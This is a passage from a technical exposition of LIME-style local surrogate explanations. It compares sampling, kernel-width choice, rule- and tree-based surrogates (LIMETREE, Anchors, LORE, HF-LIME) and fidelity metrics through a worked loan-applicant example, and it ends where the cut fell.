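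Neither answer is wrong. The Shapley values divide up the gap between her and the reference applicant, while the narrow LIME coefficients show what she would gain by correcting one thing. Gaudel and colleagues therefore treat the methods as complementary. If a bank prints either set of numbers without saying what it measures, she has to guess.

KernelSHAP doesn't require choosing a kernel width, but it still needs a baseline and has to sample. Forty features can be switched on or off in about a trillion combinations, so in practice it approximates the Shapley values from a small sample of them, and its results vary from run to run, as LIME's do.

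### Drawing enough samples

The random error in a surrogate's coefficients usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. When the kernel gives most samples a negligible weight, only a few of the thousands of queries have much effect on the fit. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on 100 ImageNet photographs by running LIME with ten random seeds and comparing the 20 top-ranked segments. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index (the number of shared segments divided by the number that appear in either list) was about 0.4, which corresponds to about 11 shared segments between two lists of 20.

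The first remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds LIME's weights into the sampling. It keeps each segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and then weights all copies equally. With unlimited samples, this provably gives the same explanation as LIME. With a limited number, it can be much more efficient. At a width of $\sigma = 0.5$, each segment has a 98% chance of being kept, so about 30% of the copies of a photograph with 20 segments hide at least one. LIME's even sampling would need about 50,000 copies, on average, to produce one with fewer than two segments hidden.

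Tan and colleagues say that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. Their theorems don't quite establish this, because they only show how many samples are sufficient for each method, and LIME might need far fewer than its theorem specifies. Their experiments support the claim better, since GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples than LIME at every width they tried.

The explanations' reported stability with 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25 is suspect. At that width, the formula keeps each segment with a probability of 0.9999999. Among 400 copies of a photograph with 20 segments, the chance that any copy has a hidden segment is about one in a thousand. If the experiment followed the formula, the explanations agreed because the network had scored the same photograph repeatedly.

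A second version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids this problem by adding small random amounts to the features, so every sample differs from the photograph. It also removes what Tan and colleagues call bias. LIME's samples all lie between the photograph and the replacement colour, so if that colour is black, LIME can darken a segment but never brighten it. GLIME-Gauss changes the features in both directions and needs no replacement colour. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples. With 2,048 samples, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and every version of GLIME did better.

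Other methods decide how many samples to draw while they run. MeLIME adds samples in batches and stops when the coefficients and the fitting error have settled. This rule can stop too soon, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and so changes the result less. Adding 100 samples to a simple average of 10,000 typically moves it by only a tenth of its remaining random error.

According to Tan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME uses hypothesis tests to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. It is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME. Suppose that after 1,000 samples, debt is more important than account age by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02. Chance could easily have produced that difference. With 4,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.01, and a difference of the same size would be fairly convincing. The extra samples substantially increase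 computing time.

BayLIME is meant to make better use of the existing samples. Knab and colleagues describe it as LIME with Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with a prior, an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand. Suppose the prior for debt is 0.20 and counts as much as 500 samples. If two runs of 500 samples give 0.05 and 0.11, the combined estimates are 0.125 and 0.155. The gap between the runs halves, and both estimates move towards 0.20. This helps if the prior came from good evidence about the model, such as an earlier explanation of a similar case. If it came from a loan officer's beliefs about what ought to matter, the letters will agree more closely with one another and with the loan officer, even if the model works differently.

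Knab and colleagues found that when researchers compare a new LIME variant with anything besides plain LIME, they often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because both have published code.

### Choosing the width

Papers on LIME give different default widths for tables. Laugel and colleagues give 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75 times the number of features, and Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75. For the bank's forty features, these come to about 4.7, 30 and 0.75. Under the square-root kernel with Euclidean distance, an invented applicant who differs from the real one in 20 of the forty switches would get a weight of 0.64, 0.99 or 0.00000002, respectively.

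OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically. According to Gaudel and colleagues, it searches for the width that best balances stability against agreement with the model, because explanations become less stable as the kernel narrows. The search has to run separately for each input. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best width for s-LIME can also vary by input. For one deep network that classified time series, the best widths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, whereas a single width suited every input to a simple logistic regression. In their tests, the width with the highest R² was also the one at which explanations best recovered the features the model used. That supports using R² to choose a width when those features are unknown, although the team could check this only on models simple enough to read.

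Choosing the neighbourhood's size automatically still assumes that each input has one right neighbourhood. Poyiadzi and colleagues reject this assumption and suggest that users vary the size and watch how the surrogate changes. If debt counts against the applicant at every size, the bank can tell her so with some confidence. If debt counts against her at some sizes and for her at others, a letter based on one size would omit something she might want to know.

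### Letting the user set the limits

A kernel width is also hard for a loan officer to interpret, since it doesn't correspond to any group of people. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) let the user define the neighbourhood with logical rules. Their tool, CLIME, samples almost evenly from the inputs that satisfy these rules, then fits a sparse linear surrogate as LIME does. It draws the samples with programs from formal verification, which guarantee a limit on how uneven the sampling can be.

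Rules can exclude impossible cases. One study applied rules proposed by Deutch and Frost to a bank's records of marketing calls. Under these rules, for example, a student is unmarried and under 35, and a client the bank has never contacted has no date or result for a previous contact. Rules can also narrow the question to a group, such as clients the bank has never contacted.

The black boxes were ten random forests that predicted whether a client would open a deposit account. Fidelity, measured as agreement on the class, averaged 0.90 without rules and 0.89 with rules against impossible clients, so more realistic samples did not improve agreement. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues also restricted the samples to clients without previous contact. Without rules, three of the five features that the explanations listed most often concerned previous contact, which is useless information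 about people who have had none. The rules removed those features from the explanations entirely.

A second dataset, on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, gave a similar result. Fidelity averaged 0.68 for men without a college degree, and rose to 0.98 when the user added the condition that their capital gains and losses were unknown.

CLIME also controls the error in the fidelity score. The user sets a tolerance and a confidence level, and CLIME draws enough samples to estimate the true fidelity over the whole region within that tolerance at that confidence level. If the fidelity is clearly below an acceptable threshold, CLIME stops early and reports failure.

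Both increases come from reducing coverage, but the user can see exactly which cases are left out because the rules are written in the same terms as the data. However, CLIME is equally likely to sample every permitted combination, so a rare kind of client counts as much as a common one. And a fidelity of 0.98 would be unimpressive if the forest gave 98% of the people in the narrower group the same answer, because a surrogate that always gave that answer would score just as well.

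## Choosing the simple model that imitates the black box

Even with suitable features and well-placed samples, a surrogate's form limits how closely it can imitate the black box. LIME usually uses a weighted sum, in which a feature has the same effect whatever values the other features take, but in many black boxes the effect depends on those values.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Consider a black box with two switches, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a sample in which all four combinations are equally common. Suppose it computes AND, so it outputs 1 only when both switches are on. In such a sample, the least-squares coefficient of a switch is the average output when it is on minus the average when it is off, which here is 1/2 − 0. The intercept has to bring the average prediction to 1/4, so the best linear surrogate is

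$$g(z') = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$$

Suppose the black box computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one switch is on. Neither switch affects the average output, so both coefficients are zero and the best linear surrogate is the constant 1/2.

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | AND | Best linear fit | Exclusive-or | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
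| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND, the squared errors add up to 1/4 and the squared differences from the mean output add up to 3/4, so R² is 2/3. One of the predictions is also negative, which makes no sense if the output is a probability. For exclusive-or, R² is 0. A decision tree of depth 2 that tests one switch and then the other has a leaf for every combination, so it reproduces both functions exactly.

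What the weighted sum lacks is the interaction, which for two switches is

$$\delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction $\delta$ is how much more the output rises from switching on $z_1$ when $z_2$ is on than when $z_2$ is off. It is 1 for AND and −2 for exclusive-or. The best weighted sum has an error of exactly $|\delta|/4$ on every row of the table.

A surrogate can miss an interaction and still have a high R². The applicant in the Shapley value example has a 10% risk of default with neither high debt nor missed payments, 20% with either alone and 60% with both. The interaction is 30 percentage points, so the weighted sum is off by 7.5 points in all four cases, yet its R² is 0.85. Like the Shapley values, it gives each factor 25 points, although removing either one would lower her risk by 40 points.

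A narrower neighbourhood removes some of the difficulty. If the explained input is (1, 1) and the sample leaves out (0, 0), the sum $2 - z_1 - z_2$ matches exclusive-or on the three remaining rows. A weighted sum can always match the original input and every copy with one switch turned off, because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are rows to match. A linear surrogate can therefore be right about single changes. Interactions matter once two or more switches change together, as on (0, 0), where the same sum predicts 2 but exclusive-or is 0.

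A program may fail to find a tree that fits perfectly, even when one exists, because most programs grow a tree one split at a time and choose the split that reduces the error most. With exclusive-or, no first split reduces the error, so a program that stops when no split helps will return the useless constant 1/2. If the program splits anyway and eight irrelevant switches are also present, it chooses the first switch by chance and picks an irrelevant one about four times in five.

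### Why surrogates for different classes can contradict each other

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class. Suppose the bank's model chooses between approving an applicant, referring her to a loan officer and refusing her. High debt changes the three probabilities by −30, +25 and +5 percentage points, and missed payments change them by −20, −10 and +30. Each set of changes adds up to zero because the probabilities must total 100%. If the bank allows one feature per explanation, the surrogates for approval and referral will keep debt, and the surrogate for refusal will keep missed payments. Together, they imply that clearing the missed payments would lower the probability of refusal by 30 points and leave the other two unchanged, so the three probabilities would add up to only 70%.

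Feature selection causes this contradiction. If all three surrogates use the same samples, the same weights and every feature, their least-squares predictions add up to 1, because the outputs they imitate do. But the explanations would then be longer, and a reader would still have to combine three lists of coefficients, because one list alone can leave the outcome unclear. If the surrogate for refusal predicts 40%, refusal could be the most likely outcome or come second to approval at 55%.

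*LIMETREE: Consistent and Faithful Surrogate Explanations of Multiple Classes* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) gives an example with a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball. The network's top three classes were "tennis ball" (99.28%), "golden retriever" (0.67%) and "Labrador retriever" (0.04%). LIME's three explanations showed that the segment with the ball counted strongly for "tennis ball" and against both breeds, and that the dog's face counted for both breeds. But it was much harder to see how the network told the breeds apart. One segment, which may have shown the dog's long coat, counted for "golden retriever", and a different one, which may have included the ball's white stripe, counted against "Labrador retriever". A reader could not compare the two explanations directly because they highlighted different segments.

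### One tree for several classes

LIMETREE replaces the separate weighted sums with a single multi-output regression tree. Each test in the tree is whether one segment, word or bin is present, and each leaf holds a probability for every class that the user wants explained. When the algorithm chooses a split, it considers the error on all those classes together:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g) = \frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z')\;\tfrac12 \sum_{c \in C} \bigl(f_c(z) - g_c(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z')}$$

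$C$ is the set of explained classes, $f_c$ is the black box's probability for class $c$, and $g_c$ is the tree's. The factor of one half keeps the loss between 0 and 1, because the squared differences add up to at most 2, which happens when the black box gives one class a probability of 1 and the tree gives another class a probability of 1. The algorithm measures complexity by the tree's depth or number of leaves, and adds splits until the loss falls to a level the user sets.

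Because all the classes share one tree, the explanations cannot name different features for different classes. A leaf's probabilities are averages of the black box's outputs, so they lie between 0 and 1. Plain averages of these outputs also add up to 1, because each output's probabilities do. They therefore never need the rescaling that Sokol and Flach warn may be necessary if the sum exceeds 1.

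For the photograph of the dog, a tree of depth 2 first tested whether the ball was visible. If it was, "tennis ball" was the most likely class whatever else was hidden. If it wasn't, the more likely breed depended on the face. It was "Labrador retriever" when the face was hidden and, by a narrow margin, "golden retriever" when the face was visible.

A user can get several kinds of explanation from the same tree. One is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have to change for the black box to give a different answer. To find one, a program starts at the leaf containing the original photograph, finds leaves where another class has the highest probability, and works out which segments it must hide to reach each one. It then reports the leaf that needs the fewest changes. In the photograph of the dog, hiding the ball is enough to reach such a leaf.

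When Sokol and Flach hid only the ball and queried the network, it returned "golden retriever" with a probability of 97%. The small tree also chose golden retriever, but gave the two breeds almost equal probabilities. This is probably because a leaf averages over all the altered copies that reach it, and most copies without the ball lacked other segments too.

### When the tree's fidelity is perfect

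The second version of LIMETREE corrects each leaf by finding the copy that reaches it with the fewest segments hidden, running the black box on that copy, and replacing the leaf's averages with the output. For example, if a photograph has three segments, a leaf for copies in which the first and third are hidden contains (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The leaf receives the black box's output for (0, 1, 0), which has fewer segments hidden.

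A counterfactual read from a corrected tree is then exactly right, because it describes the copy that the algorithm queried. It may not be the shortest, because the program won't find a single segment whose hiding would change the answer if the tree never tests that segment. The guarantee doesn't cover the other copies in a leaf, so the tree could still be wrong about what happens when all three segments are hidden.

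A third version lets the tree grow until every copy has its own leaf. It then matches the black box on every possible row of switches. Sokol and Flach prove this for black boxes that always give the same output for the same input, provided each row of switches corresponds to exactly one input. Photographs with a fixed replacement colour and texts with deleted words meet the second condition. In binned tables, several inputs can share a row of switches, so one leaf may have to match several different outputs.

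The complete tree needs $2^d$ leaves for $d$ features, and as many queries, which comes to 256 for eight segments and over a million for twenty. Sokol and Flach argue that this size does little harm, since users see a counterfactual or an answer to a what-if question and never need to look at the tree. That is true, but perfect fidelity is then a smaller achievement than it sounds, because a complete tree is a table of the black box's answers arranged as a tree. A program could look up the same counterfactuals in the table without fitting any surrogate. The engineer had already done the simplification by reducing the photograph to eight segments.

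### How it compares with LIME

Sokol and Flach compared the three versions with LIME on three image collections (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two data tables, on wines and forest types. For each case, they explained the black box's top three classes. They switched off LIME's feature selection, which gave it its highest possible fidelity. For images, they used every possible combination of blacked-out segments instead of sampling. For tables, they drew 10,000 samples around each explained case and binned them afterwards.

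| Version | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | lower loss than LIME at two thirds of full depth | lower loss than LIME at two thirds of full depth |
| Corrected leaves | lower loss than LIME at three quarters of full depth | degraded, even at full depth |
| Complete tree | perfect | not perfect |

Correcting the leaves makes the tree less faithful to the model on tabular data because the algorithm replaces an average over many applicants with the model's output for one of them. Overall agreement also falls somewhat for images, because the corrected tree matches the model exactly on one copy per leaf but is less accurate on the rest. The corrected tree therefore has to be deeper.

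Sokol and Flach describe the plain tree as more faithful than LIME at two thirds of LIME's complexity, but the two measures of complexity are hard to compare. LIME's is its number of coefficients divided by the number of features, and the tree's is its depth divided by the same number. With 12 segments, LIME has 12 coefficients and an intercept, while a tree at two thirds of full depth has eight levels and up to 256 leaves, each with three probabilities. The experiment shows that a tree can imitate these black boxes more closely than a weighted sum can, but not that the tree is simpler in any sense a reader would recognise.

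Sokol and Flach compared the tree with LIME in a pilot study of eight people. Each participant saw photographs of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, with explanations of the network's two main predictions for each object. They then said whether the presence of one object would raise, lower or not affect the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. But all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult, although six had a background in machine learning. Sokol and Flach suspect that people misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. Eight people are too few to settle this, although Sokol and Flach worded the questions to avoid favouring either method. If a bank judged explanations by how easy its customers found them, it could well pick the one they misunderstood.

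### Rules that state where they apply

Each path from a tree's root to a leaf is a rule, for example "if debt is over 40% of income and there are two missed payments, refuse". Some explainers return only one such rule. The advantage of a rule over a list of coefficients is that its conditions show which cases it covers. Someone who reads that "bad" has a positive weight in the sentence "This is not bad." can't tell whether the weight applies to other sentences.

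Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a rule-based method called Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input meets and that nearly fixes the black box's answer:

$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies the rule}\bigr) \ge \tau$$

Here $f$ returns a class, $z$ is a randomly altered version of the input $x$, and $\tau$ is a threshold the user chooses, such as 95%. The left-hand side is the rule's precision. In the example, the rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" would be an anchor if the classifier still predicted "positive" for at least 95% of altered sentences that kept both words. The rule captures the interaction between the two words, which the bar chart does not show.

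To find an anchor, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, keeping several promising rules at each step. It estimates each rule's precision by querying the black box on altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and uses most of its queries on rules that are hard to rank. It then selects the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the precision threshold with enough statistical confidence.

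Some black boxes have no useful anchors. If a model computes the parity of ten binary features, a rule that fixes nine of them has a precision of only 50%, because the answer still depends on the tenth. The only anchor fixes all ten and covers one input in 1,024. An applicant just above the threshold for refusal can have a similar problem, since changing almost anything about her could change the decision. Her long rule is at least a sign that her case is unusual, which a short list of coefficients would not show.

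An anchor also doesn't tell her how to get approved. It identifies facts that are enough for a refusal, but the model might refuse her without them too. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds this information. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and combines candidate cases and keeps the best, to invent applicants similar to her, some with the same decision and some with the opposite one. LORE fits a decision tree to these cases, reads her rule from the path to her leaf, and then looks for the paths to approval that change the fewest of her conditions. She might learn that the model refused her because of high debt and missed payments, and that it would approve her if her debt were below 40% of income.

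Anchors estimates a rule's precision from the black box's answers, while LORE takes its rules from a surrogate tree, so a LORE rule can be wrong wherever the tree is. The bank should therefore test a promised approval with a few queries to the black box before putting it in a letter. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list the need for a genetic algorithm as LORE's limitation and say that Anchors can have difficulty with complex outputs. A rule about a class suits a refusal better than a house price, because almost any change to a house would change its predicted price at least slightly.

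### Replacing the straight line with a bent one

A linear surrogate fitted to raw feature values also gives each feature a constant effect over its whole range. Suppose a model's risk estimate stays at 20% until debt reaches 40% of income, then rises by 1.5 percentage points for each further percentage point of debt. The formula $20 + 1.5\,(\text{debt} - 40)_+$ describes this exactly. The term $(\text{debt} - 40)_+$, which is zero when debt is below 40, is a hinge function. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a model from hinge functions and choose the bending points from the data. Multiplying hinge functions of two features represents an interaction between them.

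*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, by Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, describes HF-LIME, which uses MARS as its surrogate and takes its sampler from an earlier method called LEMON. The sampler picks a random direction and distance from the explained input and queries the black box at that point. It draws the distance $r$ with a density proportional to $K(r)\,r^{n-1}$, where $K$ is the kernel and $n$ is the number of features. The factor $r^{n-1}$ accounts for the greater surface area of larger spheres. With 13 features and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5, a typical sample lies about 1.8 units from the input, so the kernel width is not the radius of the sampled region.

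Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five medical, financial and chemical datasets, using a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest of 200 trees and a neural network as black boxes. They drew 50,000 fresh samples around each case and measured the root mean squared error, the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the black box's. These are the errors at a kernel width of 0.5 on two of the datasets:

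| Dataset and black box | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, naive Bayes | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| Wine, random forest | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| Diabetes, naive Bayes | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

LEMON uses the same sampler as HF-LIME, but its simple model is linear, so comparing LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME comes close to changing one component at a time. Over all the tests, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. If LIME's error is 100, changing the sampler reduces it to about 53, and then changing the simple model reduces it to about 36. The sampler accounts for more of the improvement, although the split might differ if the simple model were changed first.

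The gain over LIME is probably inflated. On the wine data with naive Bayes, LIME's error was 0.848 at a width of 4, although a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Results like this suggest that LIME's surrogate had to predict far from the samples that shaped it, whereas LEMON and HF-LIME were tested on the same kind of distribution they were fitted on. The comparison with LEMON is fairer. Splines reduced the error by 63% for the random forest on the wine data at a width of 0.5, but by only 4% for the neural network on the diabetes data at a width of 4, and in at least one setting LEMON was slightly better.

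The explanation may lose the accuracy that the splines gained. HF-LIME treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions for each feature. An applicant with a debt of 30% is unaffected by the term $(\text{debt} - 40)_+$, but its coefficient still counts towards her explanation. Straight lines cause another problem, because MARS can write a steady slope of 2 as $2(x-t)_+ - 2(t-x)_+$. Adding the coefficients gives zero for a feature that matters everywhere, and adding their absolute values loses the direction of the effect. The low error is that of the full spline model, so a bank would also have to show its customers where the splines bend to give them the more accurate explanation.

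### Softening the splits of a tree

A tree's output jumps at each threshold, while the output of many neural networks changes gradually. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to combine the two in NDT-LIME, whose surrogate is a neural decision tree. The method first fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted samples. It then rewrites the tree as a small neural network, with one layer that has a unit for each split and a second that has a unit for each leaf. A leaf's unit switches on when every split on its path sends the input towards that leaf. At this point the network computes exactly what the tree did. The method then replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve and adjusts all the splits and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error.

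Adjusting the splits together can repair some of the damage from choosing them one at a time. But the method starts from a tree grown by an ordinary program, so a badly chosen first split may remain. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report that the method has consistently higher fidelity than linear and tree surrogates on several tabular benchmarks, but requires more computation.

They also claim that softening the splits doesn't obscure the rules, which is doubtful near a threshold. Suppose a tree predicts a 20% risk for debt below 40% and a 60% risk for debt above it, and the softened version uses a logistic curve one percentage point wide. For an applicant with a debt of 39%, the rule still gives 20%, but the surrogate returns about 31% because it blends the two leaves. As with HF-LIME, the fidelity score measures the fitted surrogate, but the user reads a simpler version of it.

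### What flexibility costs

If an engineer keeps choosing more flexible surrogates, she eventually needs an explanation of the surrogate itself. According to Shrestha and colleagues, a LIME variant called Sig-LIME uses a random forest to capture interactions. Random forests are themselves the kind of model that people use explainers to understand.

A flexible surrogate can also fit noise. When LIME draws feature values from bins, the same row of switches gives different outputs on different draws. If those outputs have variance $s^2$, fitting $p$ numbers to $n$ samples adds a squared error of roughly $s^2p/n$. With ten features, a linear surrogate has 11 numbers and a complete tree has 1,024. With 5,000 samples, the added error is about 0.2% of $s^2$ for the linear surrogate and 20% for the tree. The tree would need some 465,000 samples to bring its added error down to that of the linear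 surrogate. Because the tree will fit its training samples very closely, the engineer has to measure its fidelity on new ones. For photographs with a fixed replacement colour, $s^2$ is zero and so is the added error, which helps explain why LIMETREE does so well on them.

Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but it doesn't let a weighted sum represent an interaction. In the example with debt and missed payments, the linear surrogate is still off by 7.5 points however many applicants the bank invents. Adding one term to the sum, for having both high debt and missed payments, fits all four cases exactly and is easier to read than a large tree. With forty features there are 780 pairs, too many to include. The engineer can add only the pair that reduces the error most, but that pair may have come out best by chance, so she should test it on samples that she didn't use to choose it.

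## Measuring fidelity and tuning the explainer

An engineer who changes the features, the sampler, the kernel or the simple model needs a score to tell whether the change helped. Several scores are in common use, and the same surrogate can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Four common scores

The weighted squared error is the quantity that LIME minimises when it fits a surrogate, here divided by the total weight so that it doesn't grow with the number of samples:

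$$E = \frac{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)}$$

Engineers usually compute $E$ on the explainer's own samples. Its square root has the same units as the model's output, so if the model outputs a probability, an $E$ of 0.0025 means that the surrogate is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

Whether 5 points is a small error depends on how much the model's output varies. R² in the neighbourhood takes this into account by dividing $E$ by $V$, the weighted variance of the black box's outputs on the same samples:

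$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the average output scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

Both scores can mislead when the black box is nearly constant. Suppose the bank's model gives everyone near the applicant a risk between 70.0% and 70.2%. A surrogate that always predicts 70.1% is never off by more than 0.1 points, but it doesn't show which features matter. Another surrogate might track the tiny differences well enough to reach an R² of 0.95, but it would rank features by effects too small to change any decision. If all outputs are identical, $V$ is zero and R² is undefined. An engineer should report $V$ next to either score.

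Label agreement is the share of $n$ test inputs on which the surrogate and the black box choose the same class:

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{class}_f(z_i) = \operatorname{class}_g(z'_i)\bigr]$$

Label agreement, the share of cases where the surrogate and the model give the same class, can be computed even when the black box returns only a class. But it doesn't measure the gap between their scores, so a model that gives a risk of 99% and a surrogate that gives 51% count as agreeing if the bank refuses anyone above 50%. It is also high whenever one class dominates. If the model refuses 95% of the test applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone scores 0.95, and one that scores 0.97 has removed only two fifths of the remaining disagreement.

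According to Yang and colleagues, researchers who explained a whole model with a simpler surrogate mainly judged fidelity by the difference in the two models' predictive performance. Similar performance is weaker evidence of fidelity than agreement between their labels. If each model classifies 90% of applicants correctly but they make errors on different applicants, they perform equally well but disagree on 20% of decisions.

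Deletion tests work on any explanation that ranks features, with or without a surrogate. The tester hides the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls:

$$\Delta_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})$$

Here $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input without those features. Yang and colleagues describe this as the usual way to check local explanations of images, and report similar tests for text and recommender systems. However, $x_{\setminus k}$ may look like nothing in the training data. A network trained without photographs containing black patches may give a lower probability wherever the patches are placed. A useful comparison is to hide the same number of randomly chosen segments. If hiding the top three segments lowers a probability from 84% to 20%, and hiding three random ones lowers it to 30%, the ranking accounts for only 10 points of the drop.

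### Invented applicants and real ones

A surrogate can score well on the samples that the explainer invented and badly on real people. Take again the model that gives a 10% risk to applicants with neither high debt nor missed payments, 20% to those with one of the two and 60% to those with both. The best weighted sum for equal numbers of each combination is off by 7.5 points in all four cases. Its R² nevertheless depends heavily on who is in the test:

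| Test applicants | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, all four combinations equally common | 7.5 points | 0.85 |
| Real, half with neither problem and half with exactly one | 7.5 points | −1.25 |
| Real, half with neither problem and half with both | 7.5 points | 0.91 |

In the middle row, the model's outputs differ by only 10 points, so errors of 7.5 points are worse than always predicting the average.

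The bank can check for this by finding the few hundred customers in its records who most resemble the applicant, running the model on them and scoring the surrogate against the model's outputs. It still needs invented applicants, because the real records would never have exposed the account-age surrogate.

### Three aims that compete

Sokol and colleagues ended *bLIMEy* by listing three competing objectives for a surrogate: approximating the closest decision boundary, mimicking the black box locally, and being faithful to it globally. They planned a separate measure for each but did not define any in that paper. Of the scores above, label agreement on samples around the nearest boundary could measure the first objective, weighted R² around the applicant the second, and R² over the whole dataset the third.

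A model with one feature shows why the objectives conflict. Suppose the risk stays at 10% until debt reaches 40% of income. It then rises steeply, by 4 points for each point of debt, to 50% at a debt of 50%. Above that it rises by only half a point for each point of debt. The bank refuses anyone with a risk above 30%, so the true cut-off is a debt of 45%. The applicant owes 80% of her income, and her risk is 65%. A straight line fitted to this model depends on where the engineer fits it:

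| Where the line is fitted | Points of risk per point of debt | Predicted risk for her | Implied cut-off for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of 70% to 90%, near the applicant | 0.5 | 65% | debt of 10% |
| Debts of 40% to 50%, near the boundary | 4 | 170% | debt of 45% |
| All debts from 0% to 100% | 0.84 | 63% | debt of 40% |

The line near the applicant matches the model perfectly for people like her, but it implies that she must cut her debt to 10% of income to be approved. The line near the boundary gives her the right target but predicts an impossible risk for her. The line for all debts has an R² of 0.90 over the whole range and a roughly correct cut-off, but it badly understates how fast the risk rises just above a debt of 40%. A surrogate with bends at 40% and 50% would meet all three objectives, so the conflict comes from limiting the surrogate to one straight line.

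Sokol and colleagues hoped that measures like these would reduce the need for user studies, which in their view lack an agreed objective and often involve confirmation bias. But scores computed from outputs can't replace every user study. For example, people in Sokol and Flach's pilot study did worse with the explanations they found easier, which couldn't have been discovered from a fidelity score.

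### Choosing components by score

A bank can use the scores to locate a weak component before replacing anything. It can first estimate the highest R² its bins allow. If that limit is 0.6, changing the simple model won't help, and the bank should redraw the bins. If the limit is 0.95 but a linear surrogate reaches only 0.7, the bank can try adding an interaction or using a small tree. If the surrogate does well on invented applicants but badly on real neighbours, the sampler is the likely cause. At each step the bank should change one component, keep the rest fixed and score the result on inputs not used for fitting.

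Trying many combinations inflates the winner's score. Suppose eight explainers each agree with the model on exactly 90% of inputs, and the bank tests each on its own random set of 100 applicants. Each score then has a standard error of 3 points, and the highest of the eight scores will average about 94%. The bank can avoid this inflation by testing the winner on fresh applicants, which requires only more queries. Testing each explainer on 10,000 applicants instead of 100 would also reduce the expected inflation to about 0.4 points.

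More queries don't help when the score favours a bad explainer. In the husky photograph, for example, mean colours lowered the network's probability only from 84% to 78%. If the partly covered copies fall in between, a surrogate that always predicts 81% is never off by more than 3 points. Picking the colour by squared error would therefore select the one that hides least. R² avoids this mistake, but choosing a kernel width by R² can favour neighbourhoods where the model is easy to imitate. Even so, R² selected good widths in Gaudel and colleagues' tests.

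The bank can limit the problem by fixing the test inputs before it compares any components, so that no candidate gets an easier test. This works well for tables, because any invented applicant can be sorted into any candidate's bins. It works less well for photographs, because no setting of a candidate's switches can represent a copy that hides only half of one of its segments. The bank can also keep one score out of the selection, for instance by choosing with R² and then running a deletion test on the winner.

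### What published comparisons can support

An engineer can't easily rely on published results instead of testing everything herself. Knab and colleagues classify 23 of 48 LIME variants as attempts to improve fidelity, but about half of the variants have no available code, and many papers compare theirs only with plain LIME.

These two problems are connected, because a researcher can't easily run a rival method without its code. They also make the reported gains hard to combine. If one paper reports 30% less error than LIME and another reports 40% less, the second method may have been tested on easier data or against LIME with a worse kernel width. Plain LIME at its default width can be a weak baseline. On Laugel and colleagues' crescents, tuning the width raised agreement almost as much as their new sampler did.

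Knab and colleagues add that researchers often pick evaluation metrics that confirm the contribution they claim, and test only some of the properties that matter. A method meant to be more stable may then be tested for stability but not fidelity, so its explanations could be consistently wrong without the evaluation showing it. User studies vary in size, and some ask participants to work with the explanations while others only ask them to pick the best one. Knab and colleagues chose not to name the papers at fault and don't say how many there are, so readers can't check how common these practices were by early 2025.

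Automatic selection doesn't yet solve this. Knab and colleagues cite AutoXAI, a tool that chooses an explainer based on the type of model and the user's constraints, but they say such tools cover only standard techniques and leave out their later variants. They propose an evaluation framework specifically for LIME, which would let researchers test its variants in the same way.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

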